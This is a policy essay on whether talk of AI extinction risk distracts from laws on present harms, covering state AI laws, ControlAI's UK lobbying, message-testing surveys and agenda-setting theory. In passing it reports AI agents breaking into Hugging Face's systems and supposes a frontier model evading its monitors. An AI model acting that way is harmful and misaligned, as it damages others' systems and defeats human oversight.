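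The pattern continued in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 at the same point in 2025. Republican-controlled states passed eight of the fourteen laws on companion chatbots, and Democratic-controlled states passed six. At least six laws restricted how health insurers use AI. On frontier models, Illinois legislators had passed a bill that would require yearly outside audits, and Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. Child safety was a far more popular subject than catastrophic risk in both parties.

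One weakness of these counts is that they treat a law that adds AI images to an existing crime the same as a law that governs every automated decision about jobs, housing and credit. Many critics of extinction talk wanted the second kind most. Brennen and colleagues report that states considered dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2025 and enacted none. In 2026, Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of such protection, as Colorado cut back the broad law it had passed two years earlier. So the critics can say that states passed plenty of small laws while the important reform failed.

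Two explanations for this retreat don't depend on talk of extinction. Gluck and colleagues describe opposition from industry and free-market groups, who said that broad laws would stifle innovation and make America less competitive. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes explains part of the retreat, because opponents of a law against algorithmic discrimination see it as another diversity programme.

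After years in which one state after another passed a comprehensive privacy law, none did in 2025. Brennen and colleagues saw a similar move towards narrow laws on cryptocurrency and children's online safety. People rarely discuss human extinction in debates about these subjects, so if broad bills failed there too, something more general was probably working against them. Talk of extinction may still have had an additional effect on AI bills, but there is less left for it to explain.

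### What documents and speeches mention

Enacted laws show only part of what governments pay attention to, and a few researchers have measured what officials write and say. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills, executive orders and agency guidance. The paper recorded which of 24 risks each document mentions and whether the document describes detailed measures against them.

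| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI turning against its makers, which is the usual extinction story. Critics could fairly point to the 123 documents on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, since that worry often accompanies fear of extinction. Worse jobs and environmental damage look like the most neglected present harms, but they appear in federal documents about as often as AI pursuing its own goals. All three appear much less often than security, which suggests that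 Washington mostly thinks about protecting AI and guarding against its threats.

The totals cover all six years together, so they can't show whether discrimination received a smaller share of attention after the spring of 2023. They also count a failed proposal the same as a major executive order, and leave out general laws that apply to AI without naming it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified the documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the underlying project, warns that its method tends to find coverage of a risk wherever a document uses the language of governance.

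The most useful research on change over time is *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Politicians talked more about AI and its effect on work over those years, although that subject still made up less than 1 percent of speeches in 2026. Extinction coverage did not stop parliaments from taking a growing interest in jobs, but the study can't show whether it slowed that growth, because it didn't measure talk of extinction.

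Of the responses to AI's effects on work that politicians mentioned in these speeches, 55.2 percent were about encouraging adoption and investment, 21.8 percent about regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent about training, and just 2.3 percent about compensating people who lose out. Parties in government leaned further towards encouraging AI than parties in opposition. For a union that wants limits on algorithmic management, the promise of economic growth therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the fear of extinction.

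Extinction may also be less prominent outside the English-speaking world than this debate suggests. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion pieces, found that long-term risk was "not very present" in them. But Swedish legislators may not have discussed the same things as the press.

### Would more have passed?

Nobody can observe what legislatures would have done without extinction talk, but it would help to compare, for example, legislatures that took up frontier bills with similar ones that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups passed two laws a year on present harms before 2023, and that afterwards the first group passed five a year and the second seven. Both groups passed more of these laws than before, but the smaller increase in the first group would support the distraction account. An equal or larger increase in the first group would count against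 it.

The limited data available suggest that lawmakers were not distracted. MultiState has counted 271 major state actions on AI, including regulations and executive orders. California leads with 38, followed by Texas with 16 and Illinois and New York with 15 each. Three of those four states have passed frontier bills. However, a legislature interested in technology will pass more AI laws of every kind, so California could lead the count even if SB 53 displaced a few other laws. A fairer test would follow the same committees from year to year and check whether they held fewer hearings on present harms when a frontier bill arrived.

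Staff and prestige are harder to compare. In 2023 the British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Computer Weekly describes as a £100 million body and which became the country's AI Safety Institute. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics see this as a clear case of public money and talent going to one kind of risk while officials set another aside. But the institute also took on criminal misuse at that time, including AI-generated child abuse images, so its work wasn't confined to distant dangers.

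As with donors' grants, the effect on present harms depends on where the money and the people would otherwise have gone. Researchers who can test a frontier model for biological risks might have stayed at AI companies instead of investigating hiring software on a civil servant's salary. Budget papers and the career histories of the institute's staff could provide part of the answer. The prime minister's time is a clearer loss. He met a small group of governments and companies on the summit's second day and could not use that day for anything else, but one day is a small part of a legislative year.

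If extinction talk takes up a legislature's time, bills on present harms should also die in committee without a hearing. The best-known failures got further than that. Virginia's bill on high-risk AI and California's SB 7 passed both chambers before their governors vetoed them, and Colorado's law passed before legislators delayed it and then cut it back. In those cases lawmakers had finished the work and somebody objected to the result. But Gluck and colleagues found 19 high-risk bills that never moved past introduction in 2025, though most bills on any subject end that way. No one seems to have checked what the committees responsible for those 19 were doing instead.

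## Does plain talk of extinction win over lawmakers and the public?

Plain talk of extinction has worked better with British politicians than with the general public. ControlAI has raised the subject with lawmakers in private meetings since December 2024, and about half of those it still had to persuade later signed its statement. But when researchers showed Americans short messages about the dangers of AI, the ones about extinction came last. Lawmakers in a briefing can ask questions and look at evidence, which people reading a one-line message can't do, so both results can be true.

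### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's staff send politicians unsolicited emails to get meetings, where they explain the risk of extinction and ask the politician to sign a public statement. Later they ask signatories to speak out and act in Parliament. Andrea Miotti (2026), the group's founder, says they do this "without mincing words".

The most detailed figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, and only about three of its 9 to 15 employees worked on British politicians. They held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office.

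About 48.5 percent of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so 40 or 50 of the 125 probably came some other way. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but according to the evaluation, those emails led to only five to ten signatures.

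Alfour says that policy experts warned his group that politicians couldn't hear about extinction and advised it to stick to current issues. The signatures are good evidence against that warning, but much weaker evidence that frankness works better than caution. Politicians who agree to meet an unknown group about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI also had no comparison group of similar politicians who heard only about fraud or bioweapons, so we don't know whether a softer briefing would have won more signatures or fewer.

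The group has since tried the same method abroad. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Miotti says this work led to parliamentary hearings where he and other campaigners testified. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period.

### What the politicians signed

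The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A signatory can agree that they said this without sharing their view. The statement then says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by saying that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

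This request is mild because it doesn't say what the regulation should require, set a deadline or ask for a ban. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its promise. The sentence on security goes further by describing superintelligence as dangerous in itself, but a politician who finds extinction far-fetched could still sign the whole text honestly.

The evaluation nevertheless rates the commitment as "high", a level it describes as publicly backing specific legislation, even though nobody has written the legislation that the statement backs.

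### Is 125 signatures a lot?

The evaluators call the campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose these ties and invite criticism, but they conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money.

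They chose eight well-known and fairly successful campaigns for comparison. Six sought support from members of Parliament, and the other two collected pledges from local councillors and voters. The yearly averages below are calculated from the evaluation's totals.

| Campaign | Politicians counted | Time taken | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
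| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 9 |

ControlAI does well in the table, but the comparison is tilted in its favor. The People's Pledge counted only MPs, who are harder to recruit than peers because they answer to voters and party whips. ControlAI had roughly 46 MPs after 16 months, or about 35 a year. Long campaigns also look slow when averaged over their full length, since most of their supporters may have joined early. A fairer test would compare each campaign's first 16 months.

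The evaluation also reports that ControlAI reached 8.9 percent of "all parliamentarians", against 6.8 percent of councillors for the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. ControlAI's 125 signatories are 8.9 percent of about 1,400, roughly the combined membership of the Commons and Lords, but 32 of them sit in neither house. The 93 who do are about 6.6 percent of that membership.

ControlAI compares best with other campaigns on signatures won per year of staff time. Its three parliamentary staff won about 31 each per year. The same calculation gives 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge and 22 to 45 for Zero Hour, which could also rely on 75,000 registered supporters. ControlAI therefore looks efficient but not clearly ahead, although it started with a much less familiar subject. Parliament had already adopted a net zero target when Zero Hour began, and 61 percent of the public wanted an EU referendum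 before the People's Pledge existed.

### Do the signatories care?

A sceptic who went through the 112 names that ControlAI had in February 2026 counted only 35 of the 650 MPs in the Commons. He picked five of them at random and looked up what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four he found nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate. He doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their top five concerns. He took the 33 signatures on the chatbot motion as a sign that a few dozen MPs will sign almost anything critical of AI.

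Five names are too few to reveal much about the other 107, and someone can take a danger seriously without posting about it. But the sceptic's main point is sound. Politicians risk little by signing, so a list of signatures can't show how many of them would give up a favoured bill or defy their party over AI.

He was also unimpressed by the House of Lords' two January debates on superintelligence, because the Lords have little power and debate several subjects every working day. Alfour replied that he had only meant to show that politicians were willing to discuss extinction. The debates do show that, and a backbench committee later approved another, for the Commons' second debating chamber.

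The signatories' later actions are better evidence of commitment. In March 2026, Lake and the signatories John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne put their names to a proposed change in the law.

### A kill switch and a ban

The proposal was new clause 12, or NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help. Eleven other MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

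NC12 would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. It defined an emergency as an AI system helping to compromise an important computer network, threatening essential services, national security or human life on a large scale. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Companies could have challenged an intervention in the High Court. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

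The clause doesn't contain the word "extinction". Miotti also promoted it on other grounds, arguing that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't shut it down, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. So ControlAI may speak plainly in briefings, but its first attempt at legislation used the familiar language of cybersecurity and national security.

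The Commons had still not considered the clause on 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it for debate on 16 June, among many other amendments on subjects such as food shops, elections and parts made abroad. The bill then went to the Lords, where peers were proposing their own changes by mid-August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September that the government had rejected the idea of a kill switch and that its long-promised AI bill had yet to appear.

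That month Sobel introduced his own bill. ControlAI drafted it too, and it is much bolder than the statement. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can get around or disable the human authorities meant to control it. The government would also have to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

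Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but that the government had said it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026. Bills from individual members seldom become law without government support, so this one will probably fail.

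Still, more than 70 people backing a ban is a stronger result than 93 at Westminster backing a vague promise. It supports Alfour's hope that small commitments can lead to harder ones. But in July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of those who backed the ban may have done so because of the attack and never met anyone from ControlAI.

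The same uncertainty applies to what the government did next. On 19 October it tabled its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a broad power, apparently under the same clause, to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is closer to binding regulation of frontier AI than anything the government had offered before. ControlAI had spent months asking for emergency powers in the same bill, so it may have had some influence, but peers were also asking for changes. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says Lord Tarassenko's amendments on legal powers for the AI Security Institute were a response to recent incidents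 such as the Hugging Face attack.

ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while AI companies meet the ministers who decide which amendments the government tables. Its briefings have put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda but have not yet led to any law.

### Which messages move the public?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the preprint in which extinction ranked last among the messages tested, comes from people who want governments to prevent AI catastrophes and so are unlikely to have wanted to find that warnings of catastrophe fail. Its authors include staff of the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI, and of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

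In October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which was most and which was least likely to make the person act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly by making them choose. Each message appeared more than three times per person on average, or about 3,500 times in all.

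Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, this held for every demographic group, but in its own breakdown existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

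The ranking is relative, so last place doesn't mean that the extinction messages had no effect or put people off. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly chosen message can greatly lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about AI being a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real did so badly that the average would have been neutral without it.

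A campaign on jobs, the most popular theme, could hold people's attention without leading them to contact lawmakers. In focus groups, people worried a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial measured action more directly. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had sought funding in *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* for experiments with about 1,600 people. The randomised trial it published in March 2026 tested how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

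The index seems to set the top theme at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14 percent of people would act on extinction. Two teams in two countries, using different methods, both found that extinction ranked last. Jobs ranked first in the United States, but in Britain they came well behind the environment, a theme the American test had left out. Campaigners have good reason to doubt that extinction is the best way to mobilise people, but less reason to be confident about which subject should replace it.

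Turnout at real events fits this pattern. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre planned for a small town in Pennsylvania, and the developer lost the project. The numbers aren't directly comparable because marching takes more effort than signing. The residents also had a specific building to oppose and a local authority that could stop it, while PauseAI's marchers were asking for a worldwide halt.

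### Why extinction might fail to move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations, though it admits that nobody has tested them on messages about AI.

One is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. This is the weakest of the three. In a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce a classic result of the theory, although its supporters dispute how to read the data. The paper's own examples also count against it. Interest in AI regulation rose sharply in August 2025 after news of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot, and *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, raised public concern, though both stories are about death. And if reminders of death made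 everyone dismiss the message, it would be odd for half of the politicians ControlAI briefs to sign.

The paper also points out that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people guess far lower. Psychologists have documented this error since the 1970s, even among educated people who know about it. It could well make a forecast of rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic. But it explains why people might not believe an argument about the speed of AI progress, which a one-line message about extinction needn't include.

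The remaining explanation is that people engage more with things they can relate to themselves. The original research found that people remember a word better after thinking about whether it describes them, so applying it to political action goes beyond what it showed. The explanation fits the success of messages about jobs and children, and it would explain the response to *The Day After*, since many viewers in 1983 had lived through the bombing of cities. It fits the rest of the ranking less well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about mental health, even though far more people have experienced anxiety than an attack with such weapons.

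A simpler possibility is that people doubt extinction will happen, or don't see what they could do about it. Someone can find a message frightening and still tell a researcher that a different one would make her write to her representative.

### Did concern about losing control collapse?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* says that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls. It cites a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own survey. Yet campaigners have cited Seismic for nearly the opposite claim, that such concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years.

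Seismic's survey can't have measured a two-year fall by itself, because it was carried out in a single month, June 2025. It covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The 67 percent must come from an earlier survey, and the fall is real only if similar people were asked the same question in both. Neither claim includes the wording of the questions.

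Wording could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people how concerned they are that humans might lose control of AI, and 60 say they are at least somewhat concerned. If she instead gives the same people a list of twenty risks and asks which ones worry them, perhaps 36 will pick loss of control. If she asks whether it is likely to happen, the number will change again. People could answer all three questions honestly without changing their minds.

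Depending on the question, between about a third and two thirds of people seem to worry about losing control of AI, and the trend is unknown. The drop from 67 to 36 percent is not good evidence that warnings have backfired or that the public has lost interest. There is no better evidence that concern held steady, since two surveys with different questions can produce similar numbers by chance.

Survey results are more consistent on other worries. In the five countries Seismic surveyed, 60 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found that 71 percent of Americans feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 percent thought it could be used to cause political chaos.

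Support for regulation was high too. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In Britain, 89 percent wanted an independent regulator with real powers, and only 15 percent thought there was already enough regulation. By May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near where they lived, though residents who fight them usually complain about water, noise and electricity bills.

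None of this made AI a leading political issue. People surveyed by Seismic ranked it as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That fits the preprint's claim that most people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Most of the voters who backed regulation in polls had higher priorities, so a politician who read only those polls would overestimate the demand for action.

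### Should campaigners talk about something else?

The Seismic researchers conclude that campaigns should begin with jobs and children and then ask for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. In their example, public anger at a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use those rules for larger dangers. But the researchers warn that the process could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

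In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a reply written with Yudkowsky, Soares thinks the world is very unlikely to arrive at the right policy by chance if advocates avoid the subject. A rule against deepfakes does nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence, and even a rule against AI-assisted bioterrorism would differ greatly from the worldwide halt he wants. He accepts that the remedies overlap a little. But he and Yudkowsky have watched friends spend years warning officials about chatbots that help terrorists, without getting anything that would prevent superintelligence.

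The seriousness of this objection depends on the policy someone wants. An audit law written after a suicide could require a company to open its models to inspectors, who might then test for dangerous capabilities as well. That would be useful to someone who wants frontier models to meet safety standards, but nearly useless to Soares, who thinks the models shouldn't exist.

California's recent laws give him some support. The state's suicide protocol for companion chatbots doesn't obviously apply to superintelligence, and its duties on frontier developers came from a separate bill. Anger about chatbots hasn't yet produced the broader rules that the Seismic researchers hope for, though most of these laws are too new for anyone to rule that out.

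Soares also thinks that substitute arguments sound insincere. If someone privately expects extinction but campaigns on data centres' water use, her arguments will seem slightly off because she doesn't find them compelling herself. Listeners may decide that she is confused or hiding something, and then stop trusting her on everything else.

For example, a critic who shares ControlAI's fear of extinction later called the group's old campaign against deepfakes misleading, and guessed that the group had exaggerated the harm because it really wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied this and said that deepfakes enable fraud and sexual abuse, which most people consider serious wrongs. Whoever was right, the critic was suspicious because they knew what ControlAI cared about most. A voter who had never heard of the group might not have suspected anything, and no experiment seems to have tested whether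 audiences notice such a motive.

The charge of insincerity applies only to people who hide their main concern. A parent who campaigns for safer chatbots because she fears for her children is being honest, and so is a researcher who worries about both chatbots and extinction and says so. Soares says that job losses and bioterrorism are real problems, but he objects when people use them to hide their concern about extinction.

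His last argument is that if AI companies might build superintelligence within a few years, there is no time to start with familiar issues and slowly work up to the frightening one. But talking about it directly is slow as well. In Britain, sixteen months of briefings produced a list of names and an amendment that ministers rejected.

Different campaigners could also do different jobs. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on what AI campaigners can learn from the climate movement, recommends a variety of strategies in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Some climate campaigners linked a distant danger to immediate ones such as traffic fumes, while others in the movement did other work. By that reasoning, ControlAI could keep telling lawmakers about extinction while a parents' group campaigns on chatbots. This would answer Soares's charge of dishonesty,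 since each group would say what it believes. It wouldn't answer his worry about remedies, because a legislature that hears from both groups could pass only the parents' bill.

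## When does public attention turn into law, and what stops it?

Public attention can lead to law, but rarely by itself. In the best-studied cases, somebody had already drafted the law and a politician expected to gain by passing it. Most of the research covers subjects such as pollution, oil spills and company takeovers, and it includes findings that need explaining under both the silence account and the distraction account. AI bills have also faced vetoes, lawsuits, presidential orders and campaign money, which can stop a law whichever danger people are talking about.

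### Support without salience

Most published research finds that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, that the effect is larger on salient issues, and that it persists when researchers account for parties and interest groups. But the sociologist Paul Burstein came to think that these findings were skewed because scholars mostly study policies that were already salient. He argued for sampling policies whether or not they were salient.

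Suppose a legislature makes 100 decisions in a year, and pollsters ask only about the ten most famous. The legislature does what the majority wants on eight of those ten, but on only half of the other 90. A researcher who counts only the polled decisions will report that the public gets its way 80 percent of the time, while one who counts all 100 will report 53 percent. *Democracy's Denominator*, an analysis of hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across the broad range of issues.

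AI regulation has looked more like one of the 90 than one of the ten. Large majorities support it in polls, but most people rank AI below other problems. If this research is right, such support will have little effect until more people treat AI as a reason to vote for or against someone. Campaigners who work to persuade the public that AI needs rules may therefore be addressing people who mostly agree already. The finding doesn't favour either account, because a voter could start to rank AI higher after hearing that it might cause extinction or after reading her son's conversations with a chatbot.

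### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on company takeovers in several countries. Few people follow this issue, and he found that managers largely got to write the rules. Legislators had little reason to learn the subject, and they deferred to managers because managers understood the technical details and governments wanted business to do well. Culpepper thought this deference and the companies' skill at lobbying gave managers more influence than campaign donations did. But he also wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen (2021), *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). Once the public cares, companies become one voice among many, and a politician who sides with them may look bought.

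Other evidence supports him. American Affairs describes research by Mark A. Smith on more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. In Switzerland, executive pay became a public issue after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and people learned what its managers had earned. In 2013, 67.9 percent of voters approved a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries, despite opposition from business.

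Companies can also win political fights that draw public attention. Swiss business groups defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country. German banks got capital rules loosened by persuading other firms and trade unions that the rules would make it harder for small companies to borrow. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that public attention makes the contest more equal but doesn't determine who wins.

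Based on Culpepper's argument about quiet politics, we would expect companies to do best on AI questions such as what counts as a frontier model, what an auditor may inspect and when a duty begins. The EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk uses fits that expectation. The Commission justified the delay partly by pointing to unfinished technical standards.

This favours the silence account insofar as publicity weakens the industry, but anger about children and chatbots would weaken it just as well as fear of extinction. One of the cases that Morgan and Ibsen discuss also suggests a better mechanism for the distraction account than most of its defenders have offered. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, campaigned loudly on immigration and national identity while his government kept making quiet deals with foreign manufacturers. In the same way, a parliament could argue about superintelligence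 on television while officials and vendors settled the rules on hiring software in private. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that the public's attention is limited, so it can discipline governments on only a few issues at a time. But the superintelligence debate counts as a distraction only if people would otherwise have paid attention to hiring software, and few voters did before 2023.

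### Attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in a problem can rise and fall with little change in the problem itself. He described five stages. In the first, the public ignores the problem. In the second, people discover it with alarm and feel enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, they realise how much a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. In the fifth, the problem gets less attention than it did at the peak, though usually more than before its discovery.

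Downs based this on his impressions, so Peters and Hogwood (1985, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*) tested it by counting the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, 22 of the 33 changes in environmental bodies came in the 1970s and none came before the 1960s. Government activity peaked at the height of public concern or just afterwards, then fell, but not to its old level. In the areas where they could compare the years before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Much of it consisted of replacing existing bodies with new ones.

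Counting organisations is a crude way to measure policy, since a government can rename an office without changing what it does. But the pattern fits the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up within months of the 2023 extinction statement. Both outlasted the surge of interest, though each government later changed its institute's name and priorities.

If public attention surges only once in many years, what people ask for during the surge matters a great deal. This strengthens the distraction account, because critics can argue that the public's one burst of interest in AI went to the wrong danger. But Downs also explains fading interest without a rival issue, saying that people lose heart when they learn how much they would have to give up. Audits would require little sacrifice from the public, while a worldwide halt to AI development would require a great deal from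 investors, workers and users. The most outspoken campaigners may therefore be asking for the remedy that would make the public lose enthusiasm soonest.

### Accidents, scandals and bills that were ready

Sudden events may do more than warnings to put an issue on the agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon counted crises, powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences as focusing events. Thomas Birkland's much stricter definition requires an event to be sudden and uncommon, to cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and to affect a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at the same time. Even an alarming statement signed by scientists does not meet this definition.

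Only some disasters change the law. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the Exxon Valdez oil spill did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised. In the article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied how groups try to expand or contain an issue after such an event, and found that much depends on how well organised they are beforehand.

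An AI accident could resemble either disaster. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot has a victim and a company that people can name. If a frontier model evades its monitors and nobody gets hurt, the evidence may be a log file that few people can read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of such a suicide. Search figures are relative, so a large spike can make earlier interest look smaller than it was. Even so, the comparison suggests that the suicide led more people to look up regulation than those three events did.

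Corporate scandals can have a similar effect. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) surveyed 3,986 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Some read about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, while others read a neutral article about an ordinary retailer. In all four countries, reading about the scandal increased support for regulating technology companies and made people consider the subject more important. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Anger accounted for part of the change, and people on the left and right reacted similarly.

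Among the centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent. This compares the same people before and after reading, so some of the change might have happened without the article. The experiment also measured opinion shortly after reading, so it can't show how long their anger lasted. But it does show that a story with a named company and a clear wrong can raise both support for regulation and how important people consider the issue. Such a story is closer to what critics of extinction talk recommend than to a warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

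Even when the public is angry, somebody has to have a law ready. Kingdon described three things that develop mostly separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists draft, and political conditions such as elections or a change in the national mood. A law becomes likely when someone brings them together during a brief opening. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is one example. According to Prospect, the draft seemed dead until Edward Snowden revealed that America's National Security Agency was reading ordinary people's data with the help of technology companies. Viviane Reding, the commissioner behind the law, presented it as Europe's answer, and the following March only ten members of the European Parliament voted against it. The scandal was about spying and the law governs how organisations handle personal data, but the law had already been drafted when the scandal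 broke.

California's law on companion chatbots followed a similar course. Legislators were already considering the bill in August 2025, when the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. The legislature passed the bill the next month.

By Kingdon's account, each side of the AI dispute has lacked part of what it needed to get a law passed. In the spring of 2023, people who feared extinction had the world's attention but almost no draft legislation, and three years later ControlAI was still collecting signatures for regulation that nobody had written. Critics who wanted rules on hiring software had plenty of drafts but seldom a political opening. The EU had both a draft and an opening, so legislators could add duties on general-purpose models to the AI Act already before them.

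Scandals have a mixed record of changing policy, especially in the United States, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* After Cambridge Analytica, for example, Europe and California tightened their rules on technology companies, but Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law.

### The Big Ask

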